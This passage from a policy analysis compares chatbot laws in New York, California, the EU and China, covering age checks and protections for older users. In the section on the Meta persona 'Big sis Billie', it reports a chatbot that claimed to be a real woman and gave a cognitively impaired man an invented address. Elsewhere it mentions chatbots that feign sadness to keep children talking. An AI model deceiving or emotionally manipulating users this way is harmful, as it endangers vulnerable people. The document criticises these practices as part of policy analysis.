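In the first, a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," perhaps after the child describes being bullied at school. The forum points out that in New York this could be either encouragement or prohibited flattery. The word "proud" may cause more trouble than the praise, because it suggests that the chatbot has human emotions. It might also imply that the chatbot is an authority figure, since a parent or teacher would say the same thing. One kind sentence could therefore match three of the twelve features, and the law has no exception for kind remarks.

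California's law would probably allow this reply. Praising a child for reporting bullying is hardly disproportionate in this context. "I'm proud" might still count as claiming to have emotions, but a single reply would not prove that the operator had failed to take reasonable measures. The law also states that its list doesn't stop a chatbot from giving children suitable information about bullying or abuse.

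Operators could avoid the problem in both states by training the chatbot to say, "Telling someone about bullying can help to stop it. Is there a teacher or relative you could talk to?" This reply expresses no pride, contains no compliment and directs the child towards an adult. Supporters of New York's law might well prefer it. But a lonely child might find it cold and stop talking before mentioning something worse.

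In the second example, a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. New York restricts the use of information about a user's health if the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The chatbot can store the child's first message but might not be allowed to use it to warn her. Even if she asked within twelve hours, the restriction might still apply, because the law doesn't define a session and a new one might begin whenever she reopens the app.

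The same clause covers mental health, where the consequences could be much worse. If a boy writes about suicide on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are in a packet, Monday's message makes Tuesday's question alarming. New York's 2025 companion law, which remains in force, requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. An operator may struggle to follow that protocol well while ignoring what the boy wrote the day before.

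California's law avoids this conflict. It requires long-term memory to be off by default, but its definition of memory excludes "information necessary to ensure the child's safety", so the chatbot can remember the girl's allergy and warn her. But the law doesn't clearly require it to do so. If an operator found it simpler to have the chatbot forget everything, the girl would get no warning, and she would have to argue that the operator's risk assessment should have foreseen the danger.

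As with the question about fasting, the chatbot could protect her without remembering anything, by asking everyone who mentions the candy bar, "This contains peanuts. Are you allergic to them?" That works for a well-known allergen in a labelled product, but a chatbot can't ask every user about every possible danger. New York could solve more of the problem by copying California's exception for safety.

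### The dispute over New York's approach

Supporters are mainly worried about chatbots that make children dependent on them. The sponsor's memo, as Brinsa summarises it, describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a child tries to leave, to make the child feel guilty and stay. A rule against emotional appeals addresses that design directly, whereas a notice that the chatbot is AI would leave it in place. Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), similarly presents the bill as a way to stop companies from simulating companionship with children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the law the country's strongest on children's AI safety.

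Adam Raine's parents, who have sued OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, also supported the law. A lawsuit can at best compensate a family after a death, so a ban that applies before anyone dies has an obvious appeal for parents in their position.

Critics mostly object that the law is too broad. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says it could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools, and that its vague wording raises free-speech concerns. The group's members would save money under a weaker law, but the examples of Abraham Lincoln and the peanut allergy suggest the complaint has some merit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which is not a trade group, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

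The Business Council (2026), which represents New York employers, criticised an earlier version of the bill for imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on conduct that deceives nobody. That version also let private citizens sue for punitive damages, which the council said would create a risk that companies could not calculate. The signed version provides only for suits by the attorney general, so the second complaint is now much weaker. The first still applies, because the final text contains no defence for an operator that took every sensible precaution.

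Process duties have critics too. According to an analysis of an earlier draft of SB 1119 written for the California State Assembly, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce considered the draft too prescriptive and burdensome, and another group said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. California's audits start later for smaller operators, which eases that problem but leaves children using unaudited chatbots from those operators until 2032.

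New York's strict rule suits sexually explicit replies and replies that encourage a child to keep secrets from adults. A single such reply can do serious harm, and a chatbot has no good reason to produce one. The rule is poorly suited to flattery and opinions, which do harm mainly when they accumulate. For these, the law could require reasonable measures, or penalise a pattern across many conversations instead of one reply. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features rather than content, and reviewing a law's effects after it passes. New York's law names design features but defines most of them by the words the chatbot produces, so it comes close to regulating content.

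Neither law does much about social bias. New York's twelve features don't include unequal treatment. California's risk assessment covers illegal discrimination, but only against children who use the chatbot. A chatbot could therefore describe every grandmother as frail and confused without breaking either law.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies different kinds of duty to different risks, and bans a few practices outright. Since February 2025, for example, nobody may use AI to exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects older people as well as children, and because it requires significant harm, a compliment alone wouldn't breach it. However, proving that harm is likely is much harder than checking whether a system produced a forbidden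 sentence.

High-risk systems are subject to process duties, including Article 9's duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Most chatbots are subject only to a disclosure duty. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design these chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

The Act also regulates the models on which AI products are built. Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. A European staffing agency could therefore expect to learn more about its model's limits than it would under a purely voluntary arrangement.

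Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so discrimination across millions of job applications could qualify. But a regulator would have to show that the discrimination resulted from the model's unusual capabilities, and a small model can discriminate just as badly.

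### Laws against catastrophe

California and New York have separate laws for the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It targets catastrophic risk, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to make their safety protocols available to the authorities, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

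These are process and disclosure duties, which suit catastrophes because no developer could pay for the damage afterwards and nobody can learn from a long series of them. But they don't address unequal treatment. If a frontier model gave every woman over 60 a lower résumé score, thousands of women might miss out on jobs without the harm coming near the threshold. A legislator who hears that the state already has an AI safety law should check which harms it covers.

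### Matching duties to harms

A drafter can choose a duty for each harm by asking who can notice it and how completely an operator can prevent it. Lawsuits can deal with some injuries that victims recognise, but harms that appear only across many outputs need a compulsory test. When a system scores job applicants, it is practical to limit the difference in scores between résumés that differ only in age, because the test is cheap and the scores should clearly match. No comparable limit exists for portrayals of older people, because people disagree about what those portrayals should be compared with.

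| Harm | Main duty | Supporting duty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Output prohibition | Process duty to test the filters under attack | The content has no legitimate use |
| Dangerous medical advice | Process duty | Liability after harm | Some errors will remain, and an injured user can often prove one |
| Emotional dependence in children | Process duty, with strict rules for settings | Liability after harm | The harm builds up over many conversations |
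| Lower scores for older job applicants | Performance standard | Disclosure to applicants | A test can detect what an applicant can't |
| Demeaning portrayals of older people | Process duty to test many outputs | Disclosure of the results | One picture proves nothing, and a ban would face free-speech objections |
| Worse service for some dialects or languages | Disclosure of results for each group | Process duty to investigate large gaps | Customers can compare products if they have the figures |
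| Catastrophes such as a biological attack | Process duty before release | Disclosure of incidents to the authorities | Compensation would come too late |

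## Protecting children with age checks

New York's ban on flattering children and California's two-hour daily limit can protect a child only if the operator knows the user is a child. A 13-year-old and a 40-year-old may both type "write a poem about my dog", and the operator can't tell them apart from those words. To find the children, the operator has to check the adults too. Winecoff (2026) argues in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* that the success of such protections will depend partly on how companies determine who qualifies for them.

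### Ways to establish a user's age

The cheapest method of age assurance is self-declaration, in which users type a date of birth or tick a box. It reveals very little about them, but a 13-year-old can pass as an adult by typing an earlier birth year. It is more reliable when users say they are minors, since few adults would claim to be children to get a more restricted chatbot.

An identity document is much stronger evidence, especially if the checker compares its photo with a live selfie to make it harder for a teenager to use a parent's licence. It also reveals the most personal information, including the user's name, face and often home address. This method excludes adults who have no valid document, such as an 85-year-old who let her licence expire when she stopped driving.

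Facial age estimation needs no document. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science, explains that the software converts a picture of a face into numbers, and a model trained on faces of known ages uses them to estimate the person's age. The software doesn't need to know who the person is, and the operator can delete the picture straight away. Because the estimates are often a few years out, services commonly set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. If the limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, anyone the software judges to be under 25 must prove their age in another way. Most adults under 25 will therefore have to do so.

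An operator can also infer age from behaviour, such as what people discuss and when they are active. Users don't have to do anything, but the operator has to analyse their activity, perhaps without their noticing. The method may mistake a teacher who asks about homework every afternoon for a child, and a new account provides little data. A related method is to check where someone has used an email address before. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, describes a company that compares email addresses with the records of businesses such as mortgage providers. This may not work for a 19-year-old who has no such records, and a child might get past the check by giving her mother's email address.

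Finally, the user's device or app store can supply an age signal. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to collect a user's age once, when someone sets up an account. Apps then receive only an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. But if a child enters a false age, every app will receive the wrong bracket. If a family shares one account on a tablet, apps will receive the same bracket whoever is using it. According to Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, the act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

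### What New York and California require

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets an operator offer the twelve "unsafe" features to a user only after determining by a permitted method that the user is not a minor. It defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. Operators can't avoid their duties by never asking users' ages, as they can under many laws with that wording, because they can't offer the features to anyone they haven't checked. An operator that removes the features for everyone doesn't need to check ages.

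The attorney general's rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, determine which methods are permitted. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) says the final rules, published on July 28, don't prescribe a technology but set standards for judging whether a method is accurate, reliable and private enough. A method must rarely misclassify minors as adults and must detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat it, according to Net Influencer's *New York sets January 2027 deadline for Kids Act*. When the rules were still a draft, KGI (2025), a research institute at Georgetown University, suggested changing how they balanced accuracy against availability, because some methods have high error rates. A very strict accuracy requirement could leave users with few methods.

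If those rules are not in force, the chatbot law requires the operator to use a reasonable age-check method that guards against cheating. The operator may accept self-declaration only from users who say they are minors. It must also offer more than one method, including at least one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

Eichen and Leong explain that California explicitly requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Many other states protect minors only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, their age. In California, an operator whose app receives the device's age signal counts as knowing the user's age range.

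The signal may be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. The operator must then reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor, under rules that the state's attorney general proposed in May and expected to finish by the end of the year. The draft rejects self-declaration but allows facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. A 15-year-old who claims to be 30 in a browser would therefore have to support the claim, but he may get through if he typed the same false age when setting up his phone.

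### Moving the threshold

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its age check misses 5% of the minors and wrongly flags 8% of the adults. It will treat 5,000 minors as adults and 72,000 adults as minors. It will flag 167,000 people, and 43% of them will be adults. This share is high because adult users outnumber minors nine to one. If the same check ran on a tax chatbot where 2% of users were minors, 80% of the people it flagged would be adults.

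Most estimation methods let the operator choose how much doubt is enough to flag someone. In this invented example, a stricter setting catches more minors but also flags more adults:

| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (misses 15% of minors, flags 3% of adults) | 15,000 | 27,000 | 24% |
| Original (misses 5%, flags 8%) | 5,000 | 72,000 | 43% |
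| Strict (misses 1%, flags 20%) | 1,000 | 180,000 | 65% |
| No check, child version for everyone | 0 | 900,000 | 90% |

Moving from the loose setting to the original one protects 10,000 more minors and restricts 45,000 more adults, or 4.5 adults for each minor. Moving from the original to the strict setting restricts 27 more adults for each extra minor protected, and giving everyone the child version raises that ratio to 720. A stricter setting mostly adds protection for the minors who look or behave oldest, because the loose setting already catches the others, and the adults it newly restricts are mostly those who seem youngest.

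Whether 27 adults per minor is too many depends on how the operator treats the people it flags. If the chatbot only stops flattering them, many adults won't mind. But an operator can avoid most of California's new duties by excluding minors altogether, and then 180,000 adults would lose access. If a good appeal process let nine in ten of those adults prove their age within a minute, only 18,000 would remain shut out.

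Appeals won't help minors the check misses, because few teenagers will complain that a chatbot treats them as adults. Protection against the most serious harms should therefore not depend on the check. In New York, a 15-year-old who passes as an adult loses the protection of the new law's ban on replies that promote self-harm. The only protection left is the suicide protocol that the state's earlier law requires of companion chatbots.

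### How accurately software judges a face

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, report the results, which NIST updated in August 2025 to cover 33 algorithms. This table gives the share of people whom three of them judged to be at least 25, using photos from immigration offices:

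| Actual age | Regula | Yoti (version 003) | Hangzhuo AIlu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

With a challenge age of 25, the figures for people under 18 show the share of minors whom the software would wrongly pass. A law that merely permitted "facial age estimation" would allow both the first algorithm and the last, which passed more than half of the 17-year-olds. Regula has a low error rate for minors, but 96% of 18-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way.

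When the challenge age rose from 25 to 28, the share of 17-year-olds who passed Regula's check fell from 2.4% to 0.5%, but the share of adults held back rose from 12.6% to 19.0%. NIST gave every age from 18 to 71 equal weight in the adult figures, so a chatbot used mainly by people in their twenties would hold back a larger share of its adult users.

Among people aged 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 algorithms judged a larger share of girls than boys to be 25 or over. The Yoti version in the table did so for 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. An operator that relied on this software would leave more girls than boys without the protections meant for children.

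NIST also compares people by region of birth, which it uses as a rough substitute for ethnicity. One Innovatrics algorithm had an average error of 2.3 years for people aged 18 to 24, the second lowest on these photos. Yet it passed about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa as 25 or over, compared with about 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe and none of the boys born there. The margin of error for the East African girls was 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which an operator would miss if it chose software by average error alone.

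Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the latest algorithms in NIST's update of May 15, 2026 had smaller average errors and smaller gaps between groups. At a challenge age of 25, Dermalog had the lowest rate of passing under-age people, at 1.7% with a margin of 1 point. (NIST calls these errors false positives because the test is meant to identify adults.) The rate depends heavily on the ages and photos in the sample, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

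In the same update, the Onfido algorithm wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young. Software that tends to overestimate women's ages would produce a gap like this, and would also let more girls through. Average errors are still large for a law with a cutoff at 18. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, the lowest average errors for people from West Africa in February were 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men.

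The 2025 tests used photos taken by officials and did not measure the effect of disguises, make-up or repeated attempts. In a one-minute phone video of one man, the age estimates tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A teenager at home can try on glasses and change the lighting until the software passes him, so an operator should limit the number of attempts and test its check on people trying to beat it.

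### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI infers users' ages from their behaviour. *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists signals such as how long an account has existed, when someone uses it and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. The prediction can override a user's stated date of birth, and OpenAI applies the safer settings when it isn't confident.

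People the system flags keep their accounts but get ChatGPT for Teens, which limits sexual, romantic and violent role play, among other things. Adults can appeal through another company, Persona, with a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the picture or document within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. It stops predicting the age of anyone who completes the check.

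OpenAI admits that age prediction "is not perfect", but neither document gives an error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode and worried that appealing would invade their privacy. Predictions can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after using it for months. In January, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in teen mode would always have a fast way to confirm their age. Its help page now says age verification isn't available for every account, although adults moved to teen mode by a new prediction can verify at any time.

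OpenAI can't estimate its error rates from complaints or from the ages that Persona confirms, because the people who appeal are mostly adults wrongly classified as minors. It would need a sample of volunteers of known age, including minors with a parent's consent. Until OpenAI publishes both error rates, outsiders can't tell how many children ChatGPT fails to identify or how many adults it wrongly restricts.

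### Privacy and free speech

If 100,000 of a million users are minors, checking everyone's age means also collecting information about 900,000 adults. A leak of this information, like a leak of stored health profiles, could do great harm, especially if it linked conversations to identity documents. The Independent reported in 2025 that digital privacy and free speech groups opposed online age checks, and that many of the laws requiring them faced legal challenges.

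Defenders of age checks can point to the limits on the data. New York's law bars operators from using it for anything else and makes them delete it immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. POST notes the argument that estimating someone's age is less intrusive than identifying them. These are good answers if companies comply, but users can't see whether a company has deleted their picture. Persona's seven days would also be hard to call "immediate". Deletion also prevents an auditor from re-examining the picture, though an operator could keep a record of the method and the result.

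The free-speech objection to age checks is that some adults will give up lawful conversations to avoid them. A woman who wants to ask anonymously about leaving a violent husband may close the chatbot when it asks to scan her face. Supporters can answer that in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But that decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, and most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for readers of any age. A stronger reply is that, unless the operator shuts out everyone it flags as a possible minor, a flagged adult may lose only a few kinds of answer, which is a smaller burden than losing a whole site.

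The New York attorney general's office has also argued that age checks were feasible, since social media platforms were already introducing them, but that voluntary use had not protected minors enough. This argument addresses companies' complaints about cost or difficulty, but not the woman's wish to stay anonymous.

Lawmakers can reduce both problems by limiting what depends on age. If adults would barely miss a feature, such as chatbot messages urging users not to end a conversation, the law can ban it for everyone, so operators don't need to know anyone's age. Checks are easier to justify for things that many adults want and children should not have, such as sexual role play, and operators can limit the checks to users who ask for such a feature.

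## Protecting older users without taking away their choices

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who was cognitively impaired after a stroke, would have passed any age check meant to keep out children. In March 2025 he packed to visit a friend in New York City, though his wife, Linda, pointed out that he no longer knew anyone there. Reuters' *Meta’s flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, an investigation published that August, reported that the friend was "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a young woman. MWN Lifestyle reports that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that it also gave him an invented address and entry code and asked whether to expect a kiss. His daughter pleaded with him to stay at home, but he left on March 25, fell in a car park near a railway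 station and died three days later.

Meta declined to comment on the death. It said only that Billie, a persona based on one it had promoted with the television star Kendall Jenner, did not claim to be Jenner. It did not explain why the chatbot claimed to be a real person. Reuters also found that Meta's guidelines had let its chatbots make things up, so the chatbot may not have broken any company rule by giving a false address.

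### Laws that might have applied

The California and New York chatbot laws were not yet in force when he died. His family could have tried to sue Meta for negligence, but they would have had to show that a fall in a car park was a foreseeable result of the invitation.

The Federal Trade Commission could have pursued Meta, since its chatbot Billie claimed to be a woman with a New York apartment, which is plainly deceptive. But the agency normally asks whether a practice would mislead people acting reasonably. It takes the viewpoint of a more vulnerable group when a company targets that group, though Meta offered Billie to Messenger users in general.

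California's SB 243 uses a similar test to decide when a companion chatbot must carry a notice that it is AI, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Billie's claims would probably have met that test. But a chatbot that never claims to be human might mislead only people with dementia, and its operator would then not have to give them a notice. Even when a notice appears, the user has to believe it over a friendly chatbot that keeps contradicting it.

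New York's new law fits the case better because its list of twelve unsafe features includes suggesting that the chatbot is human. But the law allows an operator to offer all twelve features to a 76-year-old once it has confirmed his age.

American law protects vulnerable adults in other ways. Every state has an adult protective service, which investigates abuse, neglect and exploitation. California's elder abuse law covers everyone aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose physical or mental limitations make it hard for them to protect themselves. But these laws were aimed mainly at carers who neglect people and at anyone who takes their money, and they contain no rules on how operators should design chatbots.

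Lawmakers could have protected Wongbandue without identifying him as vulnerable. A law could forbid a chatbot to tell any user that it is a real person, or to invite any user to meet it at a physical place. Few adults would lose a choice they value. The law would need an exception for fiction, since a detective in an interactive story might say "meet me at the docks", but it could require the chatbot to drop the role as soon as the user mentions real travel plans, such as buying a train ticket.

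### Europe's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which bans exploiting people's vulnerability, fits his situation more closely than any of these American laws. If he had lived in Brussels, a regulator could have argued that his impairment was a disability, that the invitation distorted his behaviour by making him travel to meet someone who did not exist, and that his death was significant harm. The regulator would not have needed to prove that Meta intended this, because the ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose.

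Meta and the regulator would probably have argued most over the word "exploits". Meta could have said that Billie flirted with everyone and took no particular advantage of his impairment. The regulator could have replied that a persona built to keep people talking will take advantage of whatever weakness a user has. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company has good reason to avoid such a dispute.

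The ban would protect a disabled person of 45 as well as one of 76, and it leaves healthy older people free to use whatever they like. But it doesn't tell an operator how to recognise a vulnerable user, and it does nothing about smaller harms. For example, it probably wouldn't protect a man who pays $20 a month to talk to a companion he believes is real, because that harm wouldn't count as significant.

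### Scam emails written by AI

Chatbots can also harm older people who have never used them. Reuters and a researcher tested AI-written scam emails on 108 older American volunteers, and about 11% clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025). That is only about 12 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6% to 18%. The test included no younger people, so it doesn't show that older people are easier to fool. It also doesn't show how many of those who clicked would have lost money.

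Even so, a low rate is profitable for a criminal who can send emails almost for free. If a scammer emails a million older people, 11% click, and one in 200 of those who click loses $5,000, the scammer takes $2.75 million from 550 people.

In this case the chatbot's user is the scammer, so a clause that protects "older users" does not help the 550 victims. Developers can train models to refuse such requests and watch for accounts that make them in bulk. Banks can look for suspicious payments, although their tools may wrongly flag honest older customers more often than younger ones. Older people can also ask a chatbot whether a suspicious email is a scam, and a law that limited their access could take that help away.

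### Differences between people of the same age

Age is a poor guide for an operator deciding who needs protection. One 76-year-old may run a company while another can't follow a bus timetable, and the second may have been just as capable as the first a year earlier. Isolation is a poor guide too. Wongbandue had a wife and daughter who tried to stop him, so a rule for people who live alone and have no family would not have covered him.

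Experience with technology also varies, and experience with one kind doesn't guarantee experience with another. *AI Companions*, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's guide for people who work with older adults, cites a 2025 survey of almost 700 people over 60 by AARP, an American organisation for older people. In it, 58% relied heavily on technology every day, and 84% were just beginning to use AI. If both figures cover everyone surveyed, at least 42% belonged to both groups. These people may be comfortable with banking apps and video calls but not know that a chatbot can invent an address.

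A law that treats everyone over 65 as confused would also give legal force to a stereotype that language models already repeat, that older people are kind but not very competent. This would be inconsistent if the same law required developers to test for that stereotype.

### Companions and loneliness

Some older people have sensible reasons for liking AI companions. Marvin, an 83-year-old in a Bronx senior living facility, talks to one called Meela three times a week about sports, music and his memories of the 1950s and 1960s, according to NCOA's *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes Dena Divelbiss, 63, who has exercised more, remembered to take her ten medications and met new people since installing a talking robot called ElliQ in February 2025.

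These two value conversation and practical help, and they would lose both if a law kept companions away from older people. But their stories are weak evidence that companions reduce loneliness in general. People who dislike a product rarely appear in articles about its benefits, and Divelbiss might have remembered her medicines just as well with an alarm.

Even a study with hundreds of users can mislead if it counts only those who stay. Suppose 100 people start with an average loneliness score of 60. Half enjoy the companion and keep using it, and their average falls to 50. The other half stop, and theirs rises to 66. An operator that surveys its remaining customers will report a 10-point improvement, but the average for all 100 people fell by only 2 points. If a similar group without the companion also improved by 2 points, the companion made no difference on average.

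A good trial would therefore randomly assign people to a companion or an alternative, such as a weekly phone call from a volunteer, and keep measuring those who quit. It should also count how often participants see or speak to other people, because someone can feel less lonely without being less isolated. A woman may feel better with a companion but call her daughter twice a week instead of five times. Pennsylvania's guide warns that a companion can seem to help straight away but become dangerous in the long term. A six-week trial couldn't test that warning, because a person who seems to benefit during the trial could still be harmed later.

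Until better evidence is available, there is little reason for lawmakers to ban AI companions for older people or for care homes to use them in place of visitors. A modest rule would require any operator that advertises that its companion reduces loneliness to publish results for everyone who started using it, including those who stopped.

### What China changed

China proposed strict rules for older users of companion chatbots and then dropped one of them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on the Draft Interim Measures for Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2025) published the draft on December 27, 2025. The draft would have required operators to collect a guardian's or emergency contact's details when older people or minors registered. It also banned services that simulated an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user.

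The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises Article 15, on older users. Operators must guide them in healthy use of the service, display risk warnings prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help, and safeguard their legal rights. Anyone who read only this article might conclude that the emergency contacts had gone. City-Yuwa's *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, shows that the requirement moved to Articles 12 and 13 and now applies to everyone:

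| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give a guardian or emergency contact | Minors and older users | Every user |
| When the operator must alert that person | For an older user, any danger to life, health or property; for anyone, a stated intention of suicide or self-harm | For any user, serious financial loss or clear signs of a threat to life or health, such as self-harm |
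| Simulated relatives | Banned for older users | Banned for minors, along with virtual partners |
| When a user talks of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The operator must intervene and offer help |

The final text gives no reason for these changes. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, infers that regulators removed requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale. This is a good explanation for the change to the suicide rule, since a large operator would have needed staff to take over conversations at any hour. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger who suddenly joins a private conversation could make a crisis worse.

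Difficulty is a much weaker explanation for dropping the ban on simulated relatives, because operators must now enforce a similar ban for minors. The government may have wanted more older people to use companions. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists companionship for older people among the uses that the rules encourage. Regulators may also have thought the ban unfair. Under the draft, a 45-year-old widower could have talked to a simulation of his late wife, but an 80-year-old widower could not. But a simulated son may strongly influence a lonely man who has begun to confuse it with his real son. The final rules address that risk only through provisions that cover all users, which forbid operators to encourage emotional dependence in ways that damage real relationships, or to manipulate users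 into unreasonable decisions that harm them.

It isn't clear that either version would have saved Wongbandue. Billie was called a big sister but did not imitate his own sister, so the draft's ban might not have applied. An operator following the final rules might not have seen a trip to New York as a threat to his life. An alert could still have helped, because his family knew he was leaving but apparently did not know that his friend was a chatbot.

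An operator that breaks the rules and harms someone's life or health faces a fine of only 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $15,000 to $30,000), though regulators can also order it to stop the service. Caixin's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that the rules still led large companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to disable persona features in their chatbots. Adults who had used those features without trouble lost them too.

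### Adding mental condition to age

In *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, the law scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the Chinese rules still rely too much on age. They object that the rules divide users into minors, adults and older people but give no special protection to people with disabilities or poor mental health. They point out that under China's own Civil Code, whether someone can make legal decisions depends on mental condition as well as age. Vietnam's AI law also includes disabled people and those without legal capacity among the vulnerable groups it protects.

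They propose that operators assess users before offering them a customised partner or highly immersive role play, much as financial firms check whether an investment suits a customer. The assessment could use questionnaires, behaviour and any medical report that the user or a guardian chooses to provide. The operator could then limit risky features for some users, but would not be allowed to use the results for advertising or pricing. Users could object and ask for a human review.

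The right to object is a safeguard, since the operator may be wrong, but other parts of the plan would weaken users' control over their own lives. If a medical report and the operator's assessment differed, the operator would follow the more cautious one, so a woman might remain restricted even if her doctor found her fully capable. Dong and Wang describe the emergency contact as someone who helps a user decide and does not control access. Yet their draft wording requires the contact's consent before an operator can offer emotional companionship to someone with an intellectual disability or mental health problem. A brother who dislikes chatbots could therefore stop his 50-year-old sibling with depression from using one for companionship.

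### Three draft clauses

Suppose a drafter is choosing between three clauses. The first depends on age: "An operator must require every user aged 65 or over to name an emergency contact, and must not offer such a user a persona that acts as a relative or partner." The second depends on behaviour: "If a user appears to believe that a persona is a real person, the operator must stop the persona, explain that it is AI and offer help from a human." The third leaves the decision to the user: "Any adult may turn off all personas, name a contact and decide what the operator may tell that contact."

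The drafter can try them on three invented people. Ruth is a healthy 80-year-old who practises Italian with a chatbot that plays her cousin in Naples. Frank is 76, has cognitive impairment and thinks that a chatbot called Amy is his girlfriend. Dana is 45 and has had trouble with memory and judgement since a brain injury in a car accident. She thinks that a chatbot is her boyfriend, and she is as convinced of this as Frank is about Amy.

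The age clause protects Frank but not Dana, who won't turn 65 for another 20 years. It also fails Ruth, who loses her cousin and has to name a contact she doesn't want. She could avoid both by giving a later year of birth, because the usual age checks are designed to catch children who claim to be adults, not 80-year-olds who claim to be 60. Frank could do the same if he didn't want to lose Amy.

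The behaviour clause can protect both Frank and Dana, but only after they have shown signs of confusion. The operator may have an hour to act if Frank writes "I'll be on the 9:15 train", but it has no warning if he leaves without writing anything. The software may also wrongly flag Ruth as confused when she tells her cousin in Italian that she can't wait to visit, although she is only practising the future tense.

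The choice clause suits Ruth, but it protects Frank and Dana only if they know they need protection. Frank sees the AI as a woman he loves, so he won't turn it off. Dana's injury may have made it harder for her to notice her lapses of judgement, and even if she decides to change the setting, she may forget to.

The clauses would also affect very different numbers of people. Suppose a chatbot has a million adult users, 100,000 of them 65 or over, and a persona could seriously mislead 6,000 of the older users and 9,000 of the younger ones. Suppose also that the behaviour clause correctly flags 70% of these 15,000 people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, and that one in five of the 15,000 uses the choice clause.

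| Clause | People at risk who are covered | People at risk who are missed | Others restricted against their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6,000 | 9,000 | 94,000 |
| Behaviour | 10,500 | 4,500 | 19,700 |
| Choice | 3,000 | 12,000 | 0 |

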